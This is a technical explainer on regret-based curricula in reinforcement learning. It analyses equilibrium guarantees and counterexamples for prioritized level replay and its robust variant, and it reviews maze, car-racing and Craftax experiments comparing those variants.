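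In the merged distribution, 54% of levels are open rooms, 36% are winding mazes and 10% are sealed. Dashing returns 0.54 × 100 − 0.1 = 53.9 on average, and searching returns 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 = 53.9, so the student can't gain by changing how often it does each. Its regret is 24 in both the open room and the winding maze, so the regret-maximizing teacher can't gain either. The student's worst-case regret is R*, even though half of its training levels are random.

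This works because the regret-maximizing teacher offsets the random one. Open rooms and winding mazes reach the student in the ratio 54 to 36, which equals the 60 to 40 ratio in the equilibrium with no random teacher. As p falls, the regret-maximizing teacher has to draw more winding mazes to keep that ratio. When p is below about 0.27, even drawing only winding mazes is not enough, and the student always dashes, as it did at p = 0.2, where its worst-case regret was 60.

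With the teachers exchanged, the student's half of the proof also shows that the student's average return on random levels is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)p of the best possible. Raising p weakens this guarantee but strengthens the one on worst-case regret. In the equilibrium just described, the student averages 0.4 × 69.8 + 0.6 × 47.8 = 56.6 on the random teacher's levels, compared with 69.8 for a student that always dashes.

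### Two regret teachers

Corollary 2 covers the case in which both teachers maximize regret, as REPAIRED's generator and curator are meant to do. Since U₁ = U₂, the joint objective is also regret, and B = 0. The teachers' half of the proof then shows that π and the merged distribution are an exact equilibrium of the base game with a regret-maximizing teacher. By the minimax theorem, the student has a minimax-regret policy.

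This result does not depend on the value of p. It also does not depend on the faulty step, because the teachers' half alone is enough. In the T-shaped mazes with one teacher always on the left and the other always on the right, each teacher's levels alone would be a very poor curriculum, but an equal mix of the two leaves the student with a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible.

Jiang and colleagues say the corollary applies to REPAIRED in a theoretically ideal setting. The corollary requires a generator that maximizes the student's true regret, but REPAIRED's generator maximizes only the gap between two learning students.

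### An environment where random levels do harm

In the three-policy table, the regret-maximizing teacher could undo the random teacher's influence, but Jiang and colleagues constructed a family of environments in which it cannot. Each episode consists of a single decision, so a table of returns describes each environment fully. All levels are alike except two, θ₀ and θ₁. With 100 levels, a highest return of B = 1, p = 0.5 and a small bonus ε = 0.01, the returns are as follows.

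| Policy | θ₀ | θ₁ | Each of the other 98 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| π₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| π₂ | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| π₃ | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The first two policies are excellent on one special level and useless everywhere else. The other two do tolerably well on one special level and are the best available on the 98 ordinary levels. In the general version, 0.52 becomes Bp + 2ε and 0.26 becomes half of that.

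For every policy in the table, the returns on θ₀ and θ₁ add up to at most 1. The best possible return on each level is 1, so the two regrets add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A student that chooses between π₀ and π₁ with equal probability has a regret of 0.5 on both levels and 0.26 on every ordinary level. R* is therefore 0.5.

Suppose the student chooses between π₂ and π₃ with equal probability. It earns 0.26 on average on each special level, so its regret is 0.74 there and zero on the ordinary levels. The regret-maximizing teacher can't do better than drawing θ₀ and θ₁ equally often, and the random teacher draws all 100 levels equally often. We still have to check that the student has no reason to switch.

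- On the regret-maximizing teacher's levels, π₀ averages 0.5. On random levels it averages 1/100 = 0.01. Its overall return is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255.
- On the regret-maximizing teacher's levels, π₂ averages 0.26. On random levels it averages (0.52 + 98 × 0.26)/100, which is also 0.26. Its overall return is 0.26.

By symmetry, π₁ earns the same as π₀, and π₃ the same as π₂. The student therefore stays with π₂ and π₃, so the three strategies form an equilibrium. The student gives up a lot on the two special levels to gain 0.005 in average return.

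For p = 0.9, the construction changes the returns of π₂ and π₃ as well as the training share.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of π₂ on θ₀ | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Return of π₂ on an ordinary level | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Average return of π₀ in training | 0.255 | 0.451 |
| Average return of π₂ in training | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Worst-case regret of the equilibrium student | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| R* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
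| Upper bound from Corollary 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The excess over R* is B(1 − p)/2 − ε, or 0.24 in one case and 0.04 in the other. Apart from ε, this is a quarter of the excess that Corollary 1 allows. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim that their bound is right up to a constant factor. For every p below 1, some environment has an excess this large, so no proof could give a bound on the excess that shrinks faster than in proportion to 1 − p.

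Their calculation gives π₀ an average return of zero on random levels, but the random teacher sometimes draws θ₀, where π₀ earns B. With N levels, this adds a small omitted term, B(1 − p)/N, to the overall return of π₀. For the student to prefer π₂, ε must therefore exceed B(1 − p)/N, which is 0.005 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. With ε = 0.004 and p = 0.5, π₂ would return 0.254 and π₀ would return 0.255, so the student would prefer π₀ and the equilibrium would not hold.

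The missing term vanishes as the number of levels grows, so the claim about the constant factor still holds. The term matters more for the paper's remark that three levels are enough for the student to incur high regret. With N = 3 and p = 0.5, ε has to be more than 0.167 to keep the student on π₂ and less than 0.25 for the student's regret to exceed R*. The excess is then below 0.084, compared with 0.24 for 100 levels.

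The construction also needs a different environment for each p. If the returns stay as in the first table but the training share rises from 0.5 to 0.52, π₀ returns 0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.01 = 0.2648 and π₂ still returns 0.26. The equilibrium student then mixes π₀ and π₁, and its worst-case regret falls from 0.74 to 0.5. So the construction proves that no training share below 1 is safe in every environment, but it does not imply that a little random training does much harm in a typical one.

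### When neither side has quite finished learning

The results so far require an exact equilibrium of the dual curriculum game, and more recent work often does the same. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, for instance, states its guarantee about the student only for the case where the student and teacher reach a Nash equilibrium. Whether training reaches an equilibrium is a separate problem, but a useful guarantee should at least weaken gradually if it does not.

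The following bound does so. The derivation is original here and does not come from Jiang and colleagues. Take any policy π and any distribution μ of training levels, whether or not they are in equilibrium, and define two shortfalls:

- the student's shortfall is the best average return that any policy could get on μ, minus the average return of π there;
- the teacher's shortfall is the worst-case regret of π over all of Θ, minus the average regret of π on μ.

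Let L be the lowest average regret that any policy could have on μ. Because return and regret differ only by a constant on a fixed distribution, the average regret of π on μ is L plus the student's shortfall. Adding the teacher's shortfall gives the worst-case regret:

worst-case regret of π = L + student's shortfall + teacher's shortfall.

This is an identity. The third step in the argument for Corollary 1 holds for any distribution of levels, so L is at most R*. Therefore

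worst-case regret of π ≤ R* + student's shortfall + teacher's shortfall.

In the earlier approximate equilibrium, where the teacher put the goal on the right 60% of the time, the student's shortfall was 0.12 and the teacher's was 0.08. A student that always went right would have an average regret of 0.4, so L = 0.4. The identity then gives 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.60, which is the worst-case regret found before. The bound gives 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70.

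The derivation does not use a minimax theorem or assume that an equilibrium exists. If both shortfalls are zero, the student's worst-case regret is R*, as the theory of exact equilibria implies.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a closely related result for equilibria where one player could gain up to ε by switching and the other up to δ. It shows that R* differs by at most ε + δ from the highest average regret that a teacher can guarantee by committing to a distribution before the student chooses its policy. The identity above leads to the same conclusion, because L is no higher than that guaranteed regret and the student's worst-case regret is no lower than R*. For judging a trained student, though, the bound on its own worst-case regret is more direct.

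Applied to PLR, the two-shortfall bound improves on Corollary 1. At equilibrium the student is an exact best response to the merged distribution, so its shortfall there is zero. A share p of the merged levels has the highest possible regret, and the student's regret on the rest is at least zero. Its average regret on all of them is therefore at least p times its worst-case regret, so the teacher's shortfall is at most 1 − p times the worst-case regret. This gives two bounds:

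worst-case regret ≤ R* + (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), and worst-case regret ≤ R*/p.

The first bound halves the excess allowed by Corollary 1. The second is often much stronger. At p = 0.5, it limits the student's regret to twice R*, whereas Corollary 1 gives no useful bound. In the counterexample at p = 0.9, it gives 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, just above the true value of 0.54.

If R* is zero, a single policy is optimal on every level. It also follows that the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium is then zero for any p above zero, so random levels do no harm. Training only on replayed levels can improve the equilibrium guarantee only where different levels require different behaviour and the student cannot act optimally on all of them. This is true of the T-shaped mazes and of many mazes that a student sees through a small window.

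For robust PLR, μ is the distribution of replayed levels, but the teacher's shortfall is still measured on the worst level in all of Θ. In the earlier example, the generator never produces a winding maze and the student always dashes. If the curator replays open rooms and sealed mazes equally often, the student's shortfall is zero but the teacher's is 59.5, and further training on that buffer would not reduce the teacher's shortfall.

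## How robust replay works step by step

Corollary 1 gives its full guarantee only at p = 1. Robust PLR reaches that value through one change to PLR's training loop.

### The loop

Jiang and colleagues start with a randomly initialized student and an empty buffer for up to K levels. Each pass through the loop covers one episode.

1. The algorithm draws a replay decision. With probability r, the replay rate, the student gets a level from the buffer, and otherwise the generator makes a fresh one.
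2. The student plays the level with its current policy, and the algorithm records the observations, actions and rewards.
3. If the level came from the buffer, the learning algorithm computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the expected return) and updates the policy. If the level is fresh, a stop-gradient blocks the update and the weights stay as they were.
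4. The algorithm computes a score for the level from the recorded episode.
5. A replayed level gets its new score and a new timestamp. A fresh level enters the buffer if there is room or if it scores well enough to replace another.

Ordinary PLR differs in step 3, where it updates the policy after fresh episodes too.

The loop cannot replay anything while the buffer is empty, so ACCEL first samples enough levels to fill a set fraction of it, as the pseudocode in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* specifies. Scores are slightly out of date from the start, because the score stored after a replay describes the student as it was before the update. Many learning algorithms also update after a fixed number of steps, which may fall in the middle of an episode. *Prioritized Level Replay* saves a partial score and combines it with the rest when the episode ends, so one score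 can mix the results of two slightly different policies.

### Why the training share is 1

Suppose fresh and replayed episodes have similar lengths, and write g_replay and g_fresh for the average gradients that they produce. Per episode, the average update in ordinary PLR is

r · g_replay + (1 − r) · g_fresh,

and in robust PLR it is

r · g_replay.

The factor r affects how fast the student learns per episode, but the direction of the average update is the same as if every level had come from the curator. If fresh gradients had a weight w between 0 and 1, the training share would be

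p = r / (r + w(1 − r)).

Ordinary PLR has w = 1, so p = r. Robust PLR has w = 0, so p = 1 for any replay rate above zero. If fresh episodes last longer than replayed ones, replay's share of training falls in ordinary PLR but is unaffected in robust PLR.

In the three-policy table, a training share of 0.2 left the student with a worst-case regret of 60. Suppose the replay rate stays at 0.2, but the student no longer learns from the random levels. If the curator is perfect and has access to open rooms and winding mazes, the only equilibrium distributions of training levels are those of the game with a single regret-maximizing teacher, where the student's worst-case regret is 24.

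Setting the replay rate to 1 in ordinary PLR would also make p equal to 1, but the student would never try a fresh level, so the buffer would gain no new levels. The stop-gradient lets the designer choose how much to search for new levels without changing p. Jiang's thesis describes robust PLR as the case where the number of random-teacher episodes goes to zero, although more exactly it is the number of those episodes that the student learns from.

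### What the search costs

This search uses steps that the student could have used for learning. The table assumes a budget of 250 million environment steps and episodes of equal length.

| Replay rate | p in ordinary PLR | p in robust PLR | Steps that train the robust student | Fresh levels per 1,000 episodes | Total steps robust PLR needs to train on 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 million | 800 | 1,250 million |
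| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 125 million | 500 | 500 million |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 237.5 million | 50 | about 263 million |

At a replay rate of 0.5, robust PLR makes half as many gradient updates per environment step as ordinary PLR. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, 32 copies of the environment each ran for 256 steps between updates, giving batches of 8,192 steps. A run of 250 million steps contains about 30,500 batches. Ordinary PLR learns from all of them, while robust PLR learns from the equivalent of about 15,250.

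A comparison of robust PLR with ordinary PLR therefore has to fix either the number of steps or the number of updates. In the maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues also trained robust PLR for 500 million steps, to match the number of updates ordinary PLR received in 250 million. In the car-racing experiments, they trained both methods for the same number of steps, so robust PLR received half as many updates.

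The fairer comparison depends on whether simulation or learning updates take more computing time. A fresh episode runs the simulator and uses the student's network to choose actions, but it needs no gradient computation. Robust PLR therefore adds relatively little computing time when learning updates take most of it, and relatively more when the simulator is slow. ACCEL also has to run episodes on edited levels. If an edited level follows every replay, a replay rate of 0.5 produces one fresh, one replayed and one edited episode for every two replay decisions, so the student learns from only a third of its episodes.

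Raising the replay rate to 0.95 recovers most of the lost updates, but the student tries only a tenth as many fresh levels as at 0.5. The theoretical advantage over ordinary PLR is also smaller, because at that rate ordinary PLR already does 95% of its training on replayed levels.

### Choosing a level to replay

The curator in the theorem draws only levels with the highest regret. The one in the algorithm draws level i from the buffer with probability

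P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i),

where P_S depends on the scores, P_C depends on how long ago the student last played each level, and the staleness coefficient ρ sets the balance between them.

For rank prioritization, the curator sorts the levels by score, from highest to lowest, and computes

P_S(i) = (1/rank(i))^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank(j))^(1/β).

The temperature β controls how strongly the curator favours the top of the list. As β approaches zero, the top level gets all the probability, and as β grows, the levels become equally likely. The staleness part is

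P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j),

where c is the current episode count and C_i is the count when the student last played level i. A level that has waited six episodes therefore gets six times as much probability from this part as a level that has waited one.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the same formula but describes c as counting only levels sampled for training. This way of counting suits robust PLR because the student's policy changes only during replays. At a steady replay rate, though, the two ways of counting give nearly the same result.

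As an example, a buffer holds three levels, X, Y and Z, ranked 1, 2 and 3. The student last played them 1, 3 and 6 episodes ago, and β and ρ are both 0.3. The score weights are 1, 2^(−1/0.3) ≈ 0.099 and 3^(−1/0.3) ≈ 0.026. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.125, gives the P_S column.

| Level | Rank | Episodes since last play | P_S | P_C | P_replay | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.1 | 0.652 | 0.9 |
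| Y | 2 | 3 | 0.088 | 0.3 | 0.152 | 0.5 |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 0.023 | 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.2 |

For X, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.889 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.652. Z has a lower score than Y, but the curator replays Z more often because the student played it less recently.

### How far this curator is from the theorem's teacher

With the regrets in the last column, the student's average regret on replayed levels is

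0.652 × 0.9 + 0.152 × 0.5 + 0.196 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70.

A teacher that always chose X would get 0.9, so the curator falls short by about 0.20. This calculation assumes the curator has perfect information about regret, so the shortfall comes entirely from how it turns scores into probabilities.

Most of that loss is due to staleness. Sampling by score alone would give a shortfall of 0.05, and sampling by staleness alone 0.54. The curator's shortfall is the weighted average of the two, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.54 ≈ 0.20. If 0.9 is also the highest regret in Θ, and the student plays as well as possible on this mix of levels, the two-shortfall bound limits the student's worst-case regret to R* + 0.20. If some level outside the buffer has a higher regret, the difference adds to the teacher's shortfall.

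The maze experiments used these values of β and ρ. For car racing, Jiang and colleagues chose proportional prioritization, which replaces 1/rank with the score itself, and set β to 1 and ρ to 0.7. On the same three levels, those settings give replay probabilities of about 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46, so the level with the least regret comes up most often and the shortfall rises to 0.44. A buffer of thousands of levels would give different numbers, but a curator that makes 70% of its choices by waiting time does not purely maximize regret.

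The shortfall shrinks when the levels in the buffer have similar regrets. If all three had a regret of 0.9, it would be zero however they were chosen. Staleness therefore causes a large shortfall when the buffer contains many levels that the student has already mastered, and a small one when nearly every level in it is still hard.

### Which levels stay in the buffer

The algorithm adds every fresh level to the buffer until the buffer is full. After that, it compares each fresh level's score with the score of the buffered level that has the lowest replay probability. If the fresh level scores higher, it replaces the buffered level. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the fresh level.

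*Prioritized Level Replay*, which introduced this rule for unlimited supplies of levels, describes the result as a running buffer of the top levels. This is only approximately true, because replay probability also depends on staleness. Suppose the buffer in the example holds at most three levels and the scores equal the regrets. Y has the lowest replay probability, so a fresh level enters the buffer only if it scores higher than Y's 0.5. A fresh level with a score of 0.4 is rejected, even though Z has a score of only 0.2, and one with a score of 0.6 replaces Y rather than Z.

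Replaying Z makes some sense because its score is six episodes old and the student may have changed since. Once the student replays Z, the level has a current score and is no longer stale. If it still ranks last, the algorithm will probably remove it next.

The size of the buffer can matter. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, it made little difference to test performance in mazes with up to four rooms. In a harder environment, where the student had to find keys and unlock doors, smaller buffers gave worse results, and a buffer of 500 levels was the only size tested that did not beat uniform sampling. Unlike in robust replay, those students also learned from fresh levels, and the curator used the original score based on prediction errors.

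### Why the curator does not simply replay the top level

The theorem assumes that the teacher has access to the student's current regret on every level. In practice, a stored score reflects the student's policy when it last played the level. An outdated high score is soon replaced because the curator is likely to replay the level, but an outdated low score can persist indefinitely because the curator is unlikely to select that level again.

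Suppose the student masters an open room, so that its score falls close to zero, and then forgets how to cross open rooms while practising on winding mazes. In a buffer of 4,000 levels, the size used in the maze experiments, the room might rank 3,000th by score. With β = 0.3, the score part gives it a replay probability of about two in a trillion. Using scores alone, the curator would almost certainly never replay the room and update its score to reflect the student's higher regret. With ρ = 0.3, staleness brings back a level that stays in the buffer about once every 13,000 replays on average. This is slow, but it gives the curator a chance to update the score.

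*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposed a staleness bonus to guarantee that every transition is revisited from time to time. A transition is a single step of past experience that a student can learn from again. PLR applies the same reasoning to whole levels, which the student has to play again.

Experiments support the use of staleness, though they were done with ordinary PLR. On the Procgen games, *Prioritized Level Replay* found improvements over uniform sampling only when the curator combined scores with staleness. Using either one alone was considerably worse than uniform sampling. In those experiments, the chance of a replay rose with the fraction of the 200 training levels the student had already seen, and after it had seen them all, every episode was a replay. The later part of training resembled robust PLR in that respect, but the curator used the original score.

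The evidence for soft prioritization, which gives lower-ranked levels some chance of selection, is weaker. *Prioritized Level Replay* reports that greedy selection, which puts all the probability in the score distribution P_S on the top level, tended to perform worse than ranking. But at the best temperature on Procgen, β = 0.1, ranking already gives the top level 99.9% of the probability in P_S, so softness can hardly explain a large difference between the two rules. At β = 0.3, the top level in a buffer of 4,000 gets 87%, and the top three together get 98%. Most of the variety in what the student replays must therefore come from staleness and changes in the ranking as levels get new scores.

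These changes matter because an equilibrium may require a mixture of levels that scores alone cannot determine. In the three-policy table, the teacher draws open rooms 60% of the time and winding mazes 40%, although the student's regret is 24 in both. With one level of each kind in the buffer, proportional prioritization would draw them equally often. Rank prioritization at β = 0.3 would draw whichever level happened to rank first 91% of the time and the other 9%. Under either rule, the student could do better by changing its policy, which would change the regrets and then the scores.

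The right mixture can therefore arise only as an average over time, as the levels change places in the ranking. Jiang and colleagues draw on a related idea from game theory, comparing replayed levels to the past strategies of a level-generating teacher. In fictitious self-play, a player learns to respond to a mixture of its opponent's past strategies. They consider PLR closer to a prioritized version, which selects past opponents according to how often the player has beaten them.

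## Whether training on less data helped in experiments

At a replay rate of 0.5, the stop-gradient in robust PLR removes half of the student's updates. Jiang and colleagues tested whether students do better without those updates, using mazes and race tracks. In both environments, the students trained on randomly generated levels and then faced harder levels they had never seen.

### Mazes with few walls

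Each training maze had at most 25 walls, and each method had ten runs of 250 million steps. The test set had six fixed mazes, including spirals and layouts full of dead ends, and two types of maze that a program generates anew for every attempt. The standard errors of the individual returns were at most 0.1.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
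| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At 250 million steps, robust PLR did better than ordinary PLR in six mazes, equally well in one and worse in SixteenRooms. Both SixteenRooms means have a standard error of 0.1, so the difference could easily be chance. For the mazes, "Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" claims a statistically significant advantage over ordinary PLR only for the robust PLR students that had as many gradient updates as the ordinary PLR students.

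At 250 million steps, both students learn from about 125 million steps of replay, and the ordinary one also learns from about 125 million steps on fresh levels, so the comparison tests whether this extra training helps or hurts. At 500 million steps, the robust student has had as many updates as the ordinary one had at 250 million, but its curator has had twice as many fresh levels to choose from, which could account for some of the gain. A control without this problem would train ordinary PLR for 500 million steps too and discard half of its updates at random. The two students would then differ only in which episodes they learned from.

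The other settings did not favour robust PLR. Both variants used the same replay rate, buffer size, prioritization and score. The score, called MaxMC, estimates regret by comparing the student's highest return so far on a level with the return the student predicts, so ordinary PLR did not use its original score in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues tuned most of these settings for ordinary PLR and reused them for robust PLR. They also used three of the eight test mazes to choose settings, but the gap between the variants is just as clear in the other five, where the mean is 0.48 for ordinary PLR and 0.62 for robust PLR.

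REPAIRED averaged 0.4, compared with 0.2 for PAIRED. This difference can't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient, because REPAIRED also adds a curator.

Random mazes were already good training when they had 50 walls instead of 25, and the differences between replay methods and domain randomization largely disappeared. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the 50-wall setting was too easy to reveal differences between the methods, and they based their main results on 25 walls. But the methods also performed similarly on Maze and PerfectMaze, two test mazes that still left room for improvement.

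The benefit of replay in these mazes thus depended on the generator. When the generator could place only 25 walls, most fresh mazes were much more open than the test mazes, whereas the curated ones had more walls and longer routes. Learning only from replays made the average training maze more like a test maze, which would help the student whether or not training came near an equilibrium.

### Race tracks

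The racing experiment gives a clearer result. The generator drew a closed track through up to 12 control points, and the student used images to control the steering, accelerator and brake. The student received a reward for each new stretch of track and a small penalty at every time step. After 5 million training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the students on replicas of 20 Formula One circuits.

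Domain randomization averaged a return of 341, ordinary PLR 408 and robust PLR 534. Adding replay to random training raised the average by 67 points, and removing the fresh-level updates raised it by another 126. Robust PLR had a higher mean than ordinary PLR on all 20 circuits, though by only one point on the Dutch circuit. Their overall means differ by about nine standard errors, and the researchers report p < 0.001.

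The two variants took equal numbers of steps here, so a larger search cannot explain the difference. Both used the same replay rate and score, but robust PLR made half as many updates. The updates from fresh tracks must have made the ordinary student worse at driving these circuits, either directly or by changing what the curator later selected.

Why they did so is less clear. Random tracks were fairly good training, and some had hairpin bends like those on the real circuits. Most had few sharp turns, however, so they may have favoured driving suited to gentle curves. This resembles the compromise in the theory, where random levels draw the student away from the policy that limits its worst-case regret. But an ordinary mismatch between training and test tracks would produce the same result.

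### Test return and worst-case regret

The theorem limits the student's largest regret over Θ at equilibrium. The racing experiment measured mean return on Formula One circuits, which lie outside Θ because 12 control points cannot describe them. The tests also allowed 1,500 to 2,500 steps per episode, compared with 1,000 in training. Even if the guarantee held perfectly on the training tracks, it would not apply to these circuits.

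If discounting is ignored, a higher return on a circuit means regret is lower by the same amount. Robust PLR had a higher published mean return than ordinary PLR on every circuit, so its regret was lower on each, and its largest regret across the 20 circuits must also be lower.

The size of that regret is unknown because nobody knows the best possible returns, but they must be at least as high as the returns any agent has achieved. On the Monaco circuit, robust PLR averaged 486, while AttentionAgent, an earlier driving agent that Jiang and colleagues included for comparison, averaged 835. Robust PLR's regret there is therefore at least 349, apart from sampling error. The last column below gives each method's largest gap of this kind, calculated from the published means.

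| Method | Mean over 20 circuits | Lowest mean on any circuit | Largest gap from the best published mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 341 | 115 (China) | 567 (Monaco) |
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 (USA) | 863 (Monaco) |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 7 (China) | 579 (Monaco) |
| PLR | 408 | 84 (China) | 475 (Monaco) |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 (China) | 349 (Monaco) |
| AttentionAgent (one run) | 477 | −192 (USA) | 573 (USA) |

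Robust PLR does best in all three columns. It earned its lowest return on the Chinese circuit, where no method averaged more than 344, but its largest known gap is in Monaco, where another agent did far better. AttentionAgent beat robust PLR on ten of the 20 circuits, but a single failure gave it the third-largest gap in the table.

These gaps are lower bounds, because a better driver could raise any of them. They are also based on averages over ten runs, so they give the expected gap for a student chosen at random from the ten. A particular student could have a much larger gap.

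Jiang and colleagues also recorded the lowest return in ten attempts at each circuit and averaged it over the runs. Robust PLR had higher minimums than the other methods on many circuits, including the difficult Russian and American ones. The researchers take this as further evidence for the benefits of minimax regret.

Minimum returns are closer to a worst case than overall averages are, but they describe the worst attempt on each level, while the theorem's worst case is the worst level. Regret on a level depends on the average return there, whereas the lowest of ten attempts depends heavily on consistency. For example, a driver that earns 300 on every attempt at a circuit has a better minimum than one that earns 200 once and 600 nine times, but the second driver averages 560, so its regret on that circuit is 260 points lower.

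In a later racing experiment on the same 20 circuits, *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) included a curator that ignored regret and ranked tracks only by how much they differed from the student's earlier experience. Its students outperformed those of robust PLR by a significant margin. This is another reason to treat high returns on these circuits as weak evidence that a student has come close to a minimax-regret policy for the training tracks.

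*No Regrets* (2024) introduced a test, α-CVaR, that comes closer to measuring the quantity in the theorem. It evaluates a student on the worst α% of a sample of solvable levels. If each attempt either succeeds or fails and some policy always solves the level, the student's regret is its failure rate. A 30% success rate on the worst 1% of levels then means an average regret of 0.7 on those levels.

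Even this test can miss the worst level. If the student fails on one maze in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 mazes will probably not contain it. The test also averages over a group of bad levels, so its result is lower than the largest regret among them. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to several methods but included only one version of PLR, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the stop-gradient either.

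### Later comparisons with ordinary PLR

Many later studies use robust PLR without isolating the effect of the stop-gradient. ACCEL builds on robust PLR, so comparing the two mainly tests the value of editing levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training on a fixed distribution with robust PLR and an editing method. Switching from the fixed distribution to robust PLR both adds a curator and removes the updates on fresh levels.

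The same problem affects the results for a faster software library by several of the 2021 researchers. In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) report that after 30,000 updates each, robust PLR solved 82% of test mazes and domain randomization solved 55%. Their results table doesn't include ordinary PLR. Robust PLR also took more environment steps than domain randomization for the same number of updates, since it had to score fresh levels as well.

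However, the extra steps for scoring need not add much training time on suitable hardware. The library's standard version of robust PLR took about 5 hours, compared with 3 for domain randomization. A parallel version, which plays fresh and replayed levels at the same time, also took about 3 hours and solved 80% of the test mazes.

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, did compare the two variants directly. They gave each about 246 million steps and used the same replay rate, buffer size, score and prioritization settings as the 2021 maze experiments. When training mazes could have up to 60 walls, ordinary PLR solved 72% of the test mazes and robust PLR 66%. With a limit of 25 walls, the figures were 47% and 46%. (Domain randomization solved 69% and 54%, so neither variant had a clear advantage over random training.)

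The difference of six percentage points is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it is not good evidence that the stop-gradient did harm. The 25-wall result is the closest to a repeat of the 2021 comparison at equal steps, which was inconclusive, and it shows no sign of a benefit. Coward and colleagues deliberately compared methods by environment steps, so they did not test the 2021 finding that robust PLR does better when the number of updates is equal.

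The training times also affect what counts as a fair budget. For the same number of steps, robust PLR took 1.0 hour and ordinary PLR took 1.5 hours, because the robust student skipped many updates. With equal computing time, robust PLR could have run for about 50% more steps. It would still have had fewer updates than ordinary PLR, but by a smaller margin.

(The published figures for these libraries need some care. Coward and colleagues list a solve rate of 0.70 for robust PLR in the minimax library, while the 2023 paper by Jiang and colleagues gives 0.82. The two figures may come from different versions of the paper.)

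The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a more complicated environment, a survival game in which the student gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down nine floors. Each method had ten runs of a billion steps. Ordinary PLR did best on the 20 test levels, while robust PLR was only slightly better than domain randomization.

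Matthews and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Robust PLR made fewer updates in the same number of steps, and random Craftax levels are consistently solvable and high-quality, so learning from them does little harm. Their tuned settings limit how much the first reason can explain. The replay rate was 0.8 for robust PLR and 0.5 for ordinary PLR, so the robust student lost only about a fifth of its updates. It also learned from replays for about 800 million steps, compared with the ordinary student's 500 million.

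The second reason does not fit the racing results well. Random tracks were also good enough to train moderately successful drivers, yet removing the updates from those tracks improved performance on the Formula One circuits. The difference in test levels is probably more important. The racing students had to drive circuits that their generator could not produce, while the Craftax test levels came from the normal generator. Training on fresh Craftax levels was therefore practice for the same kind of level as the test.

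The Craftax result is compatible with the theorem, because training for the worst case can reduce average return on the generator's own levels, as in the three-policy table. But the result is evidence against using the stop-gradient as a general way to raise test scores.

The table lists the direct comparisons. The figures for the 2021 experiments are mean returns, and those from *JaxUED* are fractions of test mazes solved.

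| Experiment | Equal budget | Ordinary PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, mazes with 25 walls | 250 million steps | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The same mazes | Gradient updates | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The same researchers, race tracks | 5 million steps | 408 | 534 |
| Coward and colleagues, mazes with up to 60 walls | 246 million steps | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| The same researchers, mazes with 25 walls | 246 million steps | 0.47 | 0.46 |
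| Matthews and colleagues, Craftax | 1 billion steps | Higher | Lower |

More recent work has extended PLR to larger problems but has not settled whether training on less data helps. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that PLR reached a 99% success rate in test scenarios a billion steps earlier than domain randomization. This is strong evidence for replay in driving, but because the comparison is with random training, it does not isolate the effect of learning from fresh levels.

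*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also finds that PLR outperforms domain randomization, but the student's gradients were larger and its predictions of future reward matched actual outcomes less closely. In Kinetix, a collection of physics-based tasks, PLR performed worse as the tasks became more complex, and the student's internal representations became less diverse. The paper cautions that the comparison with domain randomization does not prove that replay damages learning. If a narrow set of replayed levels is part of the problem, some training on fresh levels might help, but only comparing the two variants could confirm this.

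### The case for keeping some random levels

Monette and colleagues state that methods like PLR tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered levels. They present this as an empirical finding but cite no study and report no experiment of their own that adds or removes such levels.

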